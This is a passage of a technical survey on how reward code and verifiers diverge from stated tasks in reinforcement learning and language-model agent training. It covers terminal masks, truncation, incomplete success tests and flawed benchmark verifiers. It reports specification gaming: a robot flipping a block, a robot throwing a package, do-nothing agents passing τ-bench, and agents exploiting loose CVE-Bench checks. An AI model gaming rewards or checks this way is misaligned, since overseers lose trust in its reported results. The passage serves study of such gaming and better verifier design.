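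According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, an algorithm can solve two standard tasks by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. This is possible because the episode ends on failure when the task is balancing a pole, and on success when it is driving a car up a hill. By default, the library does not allow several of its algorithms to train on episodes of variable length.

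Penalties can create the sign problem for language-model agents. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with deductions for idling and repeated searches, and sets the reward to zero if the agent makes several tool calls in one round. With these rules alone, an agent heading for a negative score could raise it to zero by making several calls in one round. The reward code therefore raises any negative score of a valid run to zero. This removes the gain from breaking the rule, but a heavily penalized valid run still only ties with a run that broke it.

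### What the learner expects after the last step

Many learning algorithms estimate a value V(s), the return they expect from state s onwards. After a step that pays r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate for the previous state towards a target:

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. The factor (1 − d) is the terminal mask. If s′ is terminal, d is 1 and the target is just r. Otherwise d is 0, and the target includes the estimated value of what comes next.

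Suppose a programmer leaves out the mask. The target for the delivering step should be 1.0, but it becomes 1.0 + γV(s′), where s′ is the state after delivery. The agent never acts in that state, so training never corrects its value directly. A neural network tends to give similar states similar values. If it gives s′ the same value as the state just before delivery and γ is 0.9, that value converges to 10, the solution of V = 1 + 0.9V. The learned value of a delivery is then ten times what it should be, even though the reward code is correct.

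The opposite error is to apply the mask when an outside limit interrupts the episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. If it can balance indefinitely, the value of a stable posture is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The masked target for that posture is 1 when the limit cuts off the episode, but earlier in an episode the target for the same posture is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The learner's value estimate ends up as some average of the two.

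Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner should bootstrap from the last state if the time limit exists only for convenience in training. If the limit is part of the task, the learner should apply the mask, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. In their example, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but each step after the jump gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that can't tell when that is does best by never jumping.

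They also showed how much depends on this choice with a small grid that has one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1, and episodes last at most three steps. The reward code stayed the same throughout:

| Treatment of the three-step limit | Policy the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Real ending, time left not shown | Head for the nearest goal, even when it is out of reach |
| Real ending, time left shown | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
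| Interruption, with bootstrapping | Head for the goal worth 50 |

The second policy is best if the task really lasts three steps, and the third is best if it does not. The same contrast appeared with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent given the time left learned to throw itself forwards just before the limit, which gains distance but would end in a fall. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of 200. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents without a clock often do reasonably well, for instance when limits are so long that episodes rarely reach them, or when something else in the observation reveals the time.

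Suppose the environment wrongly labels the 20-step limit in the running example as truncation. An agent at the open door on step 20 receives 0.5, and the learner adds its estimate of the reward that would have followed. If the agent usually goes on to deliver the package, that estimate is about 1.0. With γ = 1, the target is then 1.5, which makes running out of time at the door look better than delivering.

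Episode endings also matter for potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a measure of progress called the potential. Suppose only delivery earns a task reward, 1.0. The designer sets the potential to 1.5 while the door is open and to zero on delivery, but forgets to set it to zero when the time limit ends the episode. With γ = 1, an agent that stops at the open door keeps a bonus of 1.5, while one that delivers loses the bonus and earns 1.0. Setting the potential to zero at every terminal state removes the advantage of stopping. At a truncation, the potential should keep its ordinary value, because the learner adds an estimate of later rewards that already includes the eventual loss of the potential.

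### Deliberately undervaluing the end

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) proposes changing the learner so that a badly chosen reward does less damage. When ordinary rewards are negative, assigning a value of zero after the episode ends makes ending it look attractive. The paper proposes the target r + γV(s′) − U at a terminal state, where U is never negative. U shrinks as the state before the end becomes more stable, to avoid unnecessary exploration.

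In a simulated task, the agent had to balance a double pendulum. Subtracting 10 from every reward made all the rewards negative. With one learning algorithm and the usual value of zero after the episode ends, this cut the average score of 12 trained models from 5,501 to 36 on the original scale, which is only a few steps of balancing. With deliberate underestimation, the agent trained on negative rewards scored 6,020, though the runs varied widely. In another test, a real robot had to swing without overloading its motors. Over three training runs per method, the usual method learned to trigger the overload as fast as possible, and only the new method learned to swing properly.

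The usual learner was working correctly in the pendulum task. When every step is penalized and falling adds no further penalty, an early fall can be the best policy under the reward as written. Kobayashi describes the subtraction as leaving the best policy unchanged, but that holds only if the agent cannot end the episode early. Underestimation works by departing from the written reward, but it makes successful endings look worse too. On one version of an arm-reaching task, it scored −11.4, against −8.6 for the usual method. Where the author controls the reward code, an explicit penalty for the pit is easier to check against the stated task.

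One learner in the same experiments did not treat endings specially, which amounts to a missing mask. On the pendulum with its original positive rewards, it averaged 1,031 with one algorithm and 9,357 with the other. A missing mask can therefore go unnoticed until someone changes the algorithm.

### What separate signals fix

Older versions of OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single signal, `done`, for every kind of ending and reported the reason separately, where many programmers overlooked it. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly. Since version 0.26, `step` has returned `terminated` and `truncated` separately, and the learner can use `terminated` alone as its mask. The developers rejected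 designs that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have kept the error. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, uses the same two signals.

The signals pass the distinction to the learner, but the author has to decide which kind of ending applies. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, reports truncation. An author who used it for the 20-step limit in the running example would mislabel the ending and also break the reward. Because the limit would be outside the reward code, `finished` would become true only on delivery, so an agent that reached step 20 at the open door would get nothing instead of 0.5.

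Both signals can also be true at once. The robotics wrapper in UniROS's *Source code for realros.wrappers.time_limit_wrapper* sets `truncated` at the time limit whether or not the task has just ended. If the environment has not separately reported success or failure, the wrapper records a failure. A delivery on the last permitted step could then earn full reward but be logged as a failure.

When an environment restarts automatically, the observation that `step` returns may already belong to the next episode, so a learner that bootstraps from it uses the wrong state. Jaxnasium stores the true final observation separately. Gymnasium offers a similar mode, and Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* leaves it to the training code either to fetch that observation or to train with the resulting error in the values.

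### When a language-model agent runs out of turns

Methods such as GRPO compare whole attempts and do not bootstrap, so a missing terminal mask cannot affect them. The author still has to decide what reward to give an interrupted attempt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two choices for single-turn answers: ThinkPrune gives zero to any answer over a length limit, and DAPO applies a penalty that grows with the excess.

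When an agent that works over many turns is cut off, the work it leaves behind, such as a half-edited code repository, may already be correct. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model to fix software bugs and at first gave zero reward to any attempt that ran out of time, turns or text before the agent submitted its work. About 20 percent of attempts ended this way early in training, and 24.3 percent of those had fixed the bug, so roughly 5 percent of all attempts were correct but earned nothing. In many of these attempts, the agent had kept writing and rerunning tests instead of submitting. Average reward declined, and training eventually collapsed.

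The revised environment automatically submits the current state of the repository and gives half the normal reward if it passes. It also shows the agent how many steps remain, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for limits that are part of the task. Half the reward is still too little for a correct fix if the stated task requires only a fix, but full reward would be too much if the task also requires the agent to submit within the limit.

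Other projects handle this differently. *MiRL* (2026) runs its tests on the final state whether the agent submitted or hit the step limit, and gives a reward of 1 if they pass. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use two rules in the same training run. An attempt that exceeds its budget keeps 80 percent of its reward in three coding and terminal environments but gets zero in an office-automation environment. They reason that office tasks rarely need long interactions, so an overrun may reflect repeated tool calls or invalid output.

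Benchmarks also differ in how they score attempts that time out. *PAST-Bench* (2026) gives them all zero. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, grades whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8 percent of the timed-out attempts it graded passed. This shows that a timeout is not reliable evidence of failure, but it doesn't show how many correct results PAST-Bench misses, because the tasks differ.

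When a server crashes, the agent did not cause the failure. PAST-Bench gives crashes zero too, whereas *Beyond Memory* (2026) reruns attempts that fail for such reasons. In training, counting a crash as zero distorts the results of the other attempts in its group. Zhang and colleagues score each attempt against the average of the others. If three attempts succeed and a fourth crashes, counting the crash would give each success an advantage of 0.33 over the average of the other three. Leaving the crash out gives each success an advantage of zero, which is correct because all three did equally well.

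Some projects partly exclude attempts that run out of budget. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) and *ScienceIDE* (2026) still count the reward of such an attempt in the group's average, but do not train the model on the attempt's text. If two attempts succeed and two run out of turns and score zero, training reinforces the two successes but does not directly discourage the other two. If every attempt in a batch runs out of budget, the model learns nothing from that batch.

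## How can a reward fire before the task is done?

Suppose the programmer of the running example leaves the package out of the delivery test:

```
delivered = agent is on exit tile
```

The agent begins the episode on the exit. If its first action leaves it there, the code gives the full reward of 1.0 and ends the episode at step 1, although that run earns zero under the stated task.

A reward fires too early because the code tests a condition that is necessary for success, or usually accompanies it, but is not sufficient. When the condition is necessary, every correct run still gets its reward, including the reference solution, so the error stays hidden until an agent meets the condition without completing the task.

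### Incomplete tests

Each test in this table could replace the delivery test by mistake:

| What the code tests | A run that earns 1.0 without delivering |
|---|---|
| The agent is on the exit tile | Wait at the exit on step 1 |
| The agent carries the package | Pick up the package behind the door |
| The agent has chosen the "put down" action | Choose it on step 1 with empty hands |
| The agent has held the package at some point and is now on the exit tile | Pick up the package, drop it behind the door, and walk back |

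The exit test is already true when the episode begins. The carrying test is false at that point, but it covers only half of what the task requires. Testing for the "put down" action checks only that the agent tried to put the object down, not that it succeeded.

The last test relies on a flag that the code sets at pickup and does not clear during the episode. Such a flag can record that a milestone was reached, but not that a condition still holds at the end. The error gets worse if `reset` does not clear the flag either, which testing a single episode would not reveal. Once the agent has picked up the package in one episode, every later episode begins with the flag set and the agent on the exit, so waiting for one step earns 1.0.

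Verifiers for language-model agents contain the same errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports two in CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The verifier looked for the pause command in the database log, but a command can appear there without having run. This inflated measured performance by 32.5 percent. Another attack required the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The verifier checked only that something had contacted the server, but the agent could contact it directly because it was on the same network. Success rates fell by 10 percent after Zhu and colleagues blocked this route.

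Checking that a message or file exists can fail in the same way. If the verifier for the Java task described earlier had checked only that the monthly report existed, an empty file would have passed. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading them accepted an empty reply.

### Flipping the block

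*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard historical case, a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot was not touching the block. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face, instead of picking it up and placing it on the blue one.

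If both blocks have height h, the red block's bottom face is at height h when the block stands on the blue one and at about height h when it lies upside down on the table. The code therefore rewarded both outcomes, and flipping the block was easier than stacking it.

Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The first condition is useful only in combination with the others, because the block is already upright before the robot moves it.

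### Why ending the episode makes the error worse

The faulty exit test gives a reward and ends the episode. Without discounting, waiting at the exit and delivering the package each earn 1.0, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer delivery. With γ = 0.9, waiting earns 1.0 and delivering at step 14 earns 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. Leaving the exit is also risky, since an agent that fails to return within 20 steps earns at most 0.5.

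Ending the episode also deprives the agent of experience. Suppose the exit is in a corner and an untrained agent chooses at random among four moves and a pickup action. Two of the moves run into walls and the pickup does nothing, so 60 percent of episodes end at step 1. Many others end when the agent steps away and then back. As training makes waiting more likely, fewer episodes reach the key. An agent that always waits never encounters the key, the door or the package, so it cannot learn what to do with them. Under GRPO, once every attempt in a group waits, all score 1.0, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from.

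A premature reward does less harm if the episode continues. Suppose the code gives 1.0 the first time the agent is on the exit, lets the episode continue, and gives another 1.0 for a real delivery. Waiting earns 1.0 in total and delivering earns 2.0, so the agent can still learn the task even though the first reward is a mistake.

Starting the agent somewhere else would not repair the faulty test. The agent would then learn to walk to the exit without the package.

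### Doing nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, shows what happens when the starting state already passes. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The verifier compares the final database with the one that the reference actions produce. For some tasks, it also looks for required text in the agent's replies.

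Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But the database is also unchanged if the agent never answers the customer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35 percent of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which output all the data it could access, passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks, because a few tasks required only short text such as "4".

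Rana and Ivanov cite the 38 percent as an example of artifact drift, and test their own tasks with a do-nothing agent for this reason.

Many of the later fixes to τ-bench correct individual tasks. *SABER* (2025) re-audited the airline and retail tasks and released a version with clearer policies and corrected answers. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and leaves out those with problems such as wrong answer keys or dates that make the request impossible. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* incorporates corrections from outside audits and tightens some of the criteria. Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, made substantive changes to the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks.

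The scoring rule has changed less. *τ²-Bench* (2025) separated the criteria into checks on the database, on what the agent tells the customer, on the actions it takes, and on goals stated in words. A task can therefore require a proper refusal, but only if its author includes the right checks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), release 1.0.0 in March 2026 added goals in words, judged by a language model, to the scoring of 112 retail tasks, but the list of goals is empty for 72 of them. The airline tasks are still scored only on the database and required text, so an agent that says nothing can still pass any airline task that requires neither a database change nor particular text.

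The original benchmark's retail tasks also still have this problem. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty attempt satisfied 5 of the 115 tasks. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the successor, goes further on the airline tasks by requiring the agent to meet goals stated in words and using a grading model to check them.

Liu's work on a public leaderboard shows how much a score can depend on tasks that require no change to the database. The leaderboard had recorded about half of one agent's episodes as failures without grading them. Liu graded them under the original τ-bench rule, and the agent's accuracy on 41 airline tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Most of the gain came from these no-change tasks. On the rest, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33.

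A model that judges the conversation should supplement the database check, not replace it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined 11 episodes in which human annotators had confirmed that the agent made a change the policy did not allow. A language model that read the conversations passed at least 10 of them. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation when it should have refused, but the conversation ended politely.

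### Testing the whole condition

The direct fix is to write out every condition that success requires. For the package, this means restoring the test for whether the agent is carrying it. For the refund request, the verifier should check that the database is unchanged, that the agent looked up the ticket, and that it told the customer the refund was not possible.

The hard part is noticing which conditions are missing. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the parts of the state that should stay the same as well as those that should change, and using goal states complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach them through random or trivial changes.

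*CrossEnv* applies the same principle when it builds the starting environment. If the task is to create a record, the pipeline does not insert that record in advance. It also checks that its rules reject deliberately incomplete or incorrect results, such as a run with one operation left out.

### Measuring change from the start

Another approach is to reward only what the agent has changed. The main part of CrossEnv's reward is

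0.85 × (P_T − P₀) − 0.20 × (V_T − V₀).

P is the weighted fraction of task checks that pass, and V is the weighted fraction of constraints that the current state violates. The subscripts 0 and T mark the start and end of the episode. The reward also deducts 0.01 for each invalid action and adds as much as 0.15 for completing the task. Part of that bonus depends on finishing in few turns.

Suppose a task has ten equally weighted checks, four of which already pass at the start. Without the subtraction, an agent that did nothing would earn 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34. The subtraction reduces this to zero, and an agent that passes all ten checks earns 0.51 plus the completion bonus. The constraint term works the same way, so the agent loses reward only for constraints it newly breaks. This penalty is fairly small. An agent that breaks every constraint loses 0.20, but it gains about 0.21 if doing so lets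 it pass another quarter of the checks.

However, subtracting the starting values, P₀ and V₀, makes no difference to CrossEnv's own training. CrossEnv uses GRPO with groups of eight attempts that all start from the same state, so P₀ and V₀ are the same for all eight and cancel when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. Subtracting the starting values would matter for an algorithm that compares rewards across tasks, because otherwise doing nothing on a task with many checks already passed could score higher than real progress on another task.

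Scoring the change between start and end also doesn't fix a test that omits part of the task. Suppose the running example tests only whether the agent is on the exit at the end, then subtracts the result of the same test at the start. Because the agent starts on the exit, waiting earns 1 − 1 = 0, and so does delivering the package. The refund request has a similar problem because the database should not change. A proper refusal and silence both score zero unless the verifier also checks what the agent looked up or told the customer.

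### Waiting until the end

CrossEnv gives its whole reward at the end of the episode, so the agent can't collect a reward for a condition that holds only briefly, and a premature success can't end the episode. But the final test still has to check everything the task requires. If the running example always lasted 20 steps and then tested only for the exit tile, an agent could earn 1.0 by standing on that tile the whole time.

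Delaying the reward makes the signal sparser. The learner gets one number for as many as 20 actions, and that number doesn't show which of them mattered. If the number is also all-or-nothing, the problem of failed groups returns. CrossEnv reduces that problem by giving partial credit for the checks that pass, although this credit still arrives only at the end.

A fixed ending also removes the reward for speed. If every episode lasts 20 steps, a package delivered at step 14 earns the same reward as one delivered at step 20. With γ = 0.9, either delivery is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, at the start of the episode, whereas a delivery rewarded at step 14 is worth about 0.25. The correct code for the running example keeps the reward for speed by ending the episode on delivery, which is safe only because its delivery test is complete.

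## Do language models turn a worded rule into faithful reward code?

Language models now write much of the reward code for synthetic environments. The model receives a task description and an interface, which lists the variables and functions the code may use. It returns either a reward function that scores each step or a verifier that checks the finished result. The model can misread the description or the interface. In the running example, it would have to recognize that "only the highest level reached counts" calls for `max` instead of addition, and find the variable that shows whether the agent is carrying the package.

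*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, holds that reward code generated from a worded rule must compile, run, and accurately reflect the original wording. Running the code tests the first two requirements, but testing the third requires something to compare the code with. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sets a stricter standard, calling a test-based reward faithful only if passing the tests corresponds to success on the true intent. Researchers use various proxies for agreement with the text, and their results depend on which proxy they use.

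### Choosing rewards by their results

Two systems from 2023 established the approach. One of them, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code with the reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions at a time. The system trained an agent on each, then gave GPT-4 the best function and its training statistics to improve on. After five rounds, the generated rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 robot tasks.

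The search selected the reward function that produced the highest-scoring robot on a fitness function supplied with the benchmark, often a simple test of task success. It did not compare the code with the task description, so it could still select a reward that misstated the description if the trained robot scored well.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that someone has to write the fitness function first. In their system, a language model derives both the reward and the metrics from the task description. This saves work, but a model that misreads the description could make the same mistake in both. They also found that the average generated reward function fails, so a user has to generate many to find a good one.

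*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied on people to correct misunderstandings. Returning error messages to the model reduced the share of faulty code from 10 percent to almost zero, but error messages can't reveal a wrong interpretation. So after training, a user watched a video of the behaviour and commented on it without seeing the code. In one case, the instruction told a four-legged robot to lie down without specifying which way up. The user noticed the ambiguity only after a full training run and asked for the other orientation, and the model rewrote the reward.

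### Debugging a generated reward

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* looks at what goes wrong in the generated code. Its main tasks are grid worlds, including DoorKey, where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The environment itself rewards only reaching the goal. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiment, writes a function with this interface:

```
reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state)
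```

Here `info` holds facts such as the agent's position, what it is carrying, and a short description of the latest event. The function can use `state` to store information until the episode ends, such as whether it has already given a bonus. The task descriptions contain no scoring rule like the one in the running example, so the model has to invent the partial credit. The study therefore tests whether the model's reward leads an agent to the stated goal, which is an easier standard to meet than reproducing a worded rule exactly.

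An audit of the generated functions found two recurring faults. One was reward flooding, caused by giving rewards on every step. For example, one function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and completed only about 5 percent of episodes. Another function gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. Without discounting, holding the key for 26 steps earned more than the one-time bonus of 0.25 for opening the door.

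The other fault was misunderstanding the interface. For example, the model confused the action numbers (0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward") or used undocumented `info` fields. When a later prompt listed every action and field, all the accepted functions passed an automatic check for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. That check would still miss a valid action number used with the wrong meaning.

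To repair these faults, the system trains an agent for 500 episodes and checks its average reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20 percent of episodes, the system warns the model that the agent may be collecting reward without completing the task. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak. The model can revise its code up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table shows the percentage of the last 100 episodes that succeeded, averaged over ten runs.

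| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Human-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Revision appears to turn unreliable rewards into good ones on the first two tasks, but the agent did better on the last two without any generated reward.

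The revision prompt contained general advice about common mistakes as well as the specific warnings, so comparing first attempts with revisions does not isolate the effect of the warnings. When the prompt gave only the success rate, the average reward and a request to improve the code, the model reached 68.6 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 percent on KeyCorridor. Adding the general advice without the specific warnings raised these figures to 87.6 and 70.7 percent. The advice therefore explains much of the gain, and the remaining differences were too noisy to attribute to the warnings.

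A stricter comparison gave both conditions the same advice and the same complete interface, and tested three models on the two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest gain was Claude Opus 5's on KeyCorridor, from 84.2 to 99.9 percent, while Haiku fell from 52.1 to 46.5 percent on the same task. Haiku had reached 86.7 percent on KeyCorridor in the main experiment, but a smaller rerun gave 55.2 percent, so the original figure is probably too high. Generating two candidates and improving the better one worked about as well as the warnings, with the same number of model calls and training episodes.

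An agent's success depends heavily on which reward function the model happens to write. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation of agents' success rates was 0.3 percentage points when they were trained repeatedly on one function, but 47.5 points across ten functions that the model wrote for the same task.

The warning rule also raises false alarms, because an agent that is making progress but not yet finishing the task has high reward and low success. In a test with three runs, turning the rule off increased success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent. Simulated running robots have no success test, so the software recorded every episode as a failure. The rule gave a warning every time, and the model removed useful parts of the reward. The method needs a correct success test before it starts, and it cannot detect reward code that gives too much reward for the key but still leads the agent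 to the goal.

### Verifiers that reject correct work

Writing a verifier can be harder than solving the task, because a solver needs only one valid solution and a verifier has to accept all of them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. The tasks involve calling software functions, changing records through tools, and repairing code. Each of 19 models wrote a verifier from a task's instruction and environment, without a reference solution.

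Yin and colleagues then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden attempts, including correct solutions that used a different format or method, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate efforts to fool a verifier. They labelled each attempt from the task requirements and checked the labels against the benchmark's own verifier, after removing tasks whose verifiers had confirmed defects. A verifier therefore counts as agreeing with the text if it gives the same verdicts as an existing, audited program.

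Depending on the model, the generated verifiers accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 percent of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 percent of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4 percent of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6 percent of invalid ones. Across models, the average acceptance rate for valid solutions was 79.2 percent for function calls, 40.2 percent for code repairs, and 27.7 percent for tasks judged by the agent's interactions or the resulting records.

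The high rejection rates are partly misleading, because a verifier that rejects everything also rejects every invalid solution. In records for nine models, such verifiers caused between 87.9 and 96.0 percent of all false rejections. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, depending on the settings. If 68 also did so in the model's main run, the other 154 must have accepted about 97 percent of valid solutions and rejected about 92 percent of invalid ones. By this rough estimate, most of the model's verifiers were nearly right and about three in ten were useless.

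A verifier that rejects everything does limited damage in training with GRPO, because identical rewards give GRPO no learning signal. The fault is also easy to detect with one correct solution. *HERA* (2026), a pipeline that writes its checks before any agent attempts the task, accepts a task only after a separate model has completed it and the pipeline has replayed the run. But one successful run can't show that the verifier accepts other correct ways to complete the task.

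Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers and traced their rejections of correct work to conditions that the task did not contain. In a shopping task with three office items, one verifier identified the items from a list of keywords that left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct attempts. Another accepted only actions on a list of permitted tools, and the list omitted a harmless database query that the task allowed.

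The models had tested their verifiers before submitting them. In eight of the 16 cases, the tests used only solutions that the unjustified condition happened to allow. In the other eight, the model submitted the verifier even though no correct solution had passed. Yin and colleagues picked these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is. More reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's overall score, and on tasks that required running code, the extra reasoning often used up the budget for tests.

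### Guidance for writing verifiers

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce such errors by giving the model better guidance. Its system writes a verifier from the task and the starting environment, without a reference solution, official tests or earlier attempts. The model receives a list of the evidence the verifier can read, a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline service, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct attempts from wrong ones.

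The study measures agreement with the verdicts of each benchmark's official verifier, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts 30 of the correct ones and 2 of the wrong ones. The verdicts match on 78 attempts, and 50 would be expected to match by chance, so κ is 0.56. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one.

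They compared Veritas with seven general-purpose agent programs, all running the same language model, GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | Best general-purpose program | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The last two rows are the fairer test, because Zhang and colleagues developed the guidance on tasks from the first two benchmarks. They ran each configuration once, and the advantage did not hold for every model. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex program did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where they could compare the two.

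More information helped only when the model also had the principles. On τ²-bench, removing the principles but keeping the other two aids reduced κ from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same program achieved with no aids. The model wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts. Even with all three aids, the verifiers accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. This supports VerifierBench's finding that generated verifiers are too strict, but the two studies share three researchers, so the evidence is not fully independent.

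Some strictness may be justified. Zhang and colleagues note that their measure counts a correctly stricter verifier as wrong when the official one is too lenient. A related problem is that the rule library adds requirements the task leaves out, such as asking a customer to confirm before issuing a refund. Checking for confirmation brings the code closer to the text if the agent's instructions include the company's policy, but otherwise it withholds reward for breaking a rule the agent never received.

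### Objectives that have to be weighed

Some descriptions name several objectives without giving their relative weights. An instruction to keep traffic moving while leaving safe distances between cars doesn't specify how much speed to give up for an extra metre of distance, but reward code needs a number. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how well language models supply such numbers in simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway traffic.

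The researchers began with known reward functions, had a language model describe each one in words, and asked a model to write reward code from the description. To measure agreement, they ranked 500 recorded runs by the original reward and by the new one, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Because the new code is compared with the original code, the score also reflects anything lost in the description.

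For a traffic reward based on average speed alone, the code written from the description had a correlation of 1.00 with the original. The correlation was only 0.17 for a traffic reward that balanced speed against distance, and 0.21 for an insulin reward focused on health risks. If there are no ties, 0.21 means that the original and rewritten rewards agreed on about 60 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. These were the most favourable conditions for a direct translation, because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the original code.

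The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, EARS, asks the model for comparisons instead of a formula. Language models first choose a few measurable quantities, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown, and write code to compute them. EARS then invents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two quantities, and a model that has read the description chooses the better outcome in each pair. Finally, EARS finds weights that fit these choices. The reward is

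r̂(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′),

where φ is the list of quantities for one step and w is the list of weights.

With the same detailed descriptions, EARS raised the average correlation over three runs from 0.21 to 0.84 for the insulin reward, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 for the traffic reward. With a less detailed description, EARS did worse than direct translation on the traffic reward. Comparisons can set only the weights, so they can't fix a reward whose chosen quantities leave out something the description requires.

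### How the agent does the task

An agent can also reach the right result in a way the instruction rules out. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot is told to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact, and push it to a target. Eureka produced a reward that taught the robot to throw the package there. The benchmark's success test checks only where the package ends up, so the throw counted as a success.

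The RDA system adds a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text. The model divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions. RDA trains an agent on each function, and the model uses videos of the results to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explain what went wrong. RDA keeps the function with the highest average score, and the model revises both the subtasks and the code.

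Lee and colleagues measure agreement with the instruction separately from success. GPT-4.1 rates how well each trained agent's behaviour follows the instruction, based on five videos and a five-point scale rescaled to 0 to 1. On four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 shorter robot-arm tasks, the ratings were closer, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka. RDA has an advantage on this measure because it selects rewards using similar ratings from another OpenAI model, GPT-5, while Eureka never uses the videos.

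The package task shows how such revisions can add requirements. An early version of RDA's reward trained the robot to lean its torso against the package and push. This succeeded every time but got a rating of only 0.30. The vision-language model flagged that the robot was not using both hands, and changed the code so that moving the package earned reward only in proportion to the weaker hand's contact. Over the remaining rounds, the rating rose to 0.68. The instruction requires contact but does not mention hands. The two-hand requirement came from the model's own list of subtasks, so the revised code withholds reward for a way of pushing that the instruction allows.

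## How often do reward code and stated task disagree, and in which direction?

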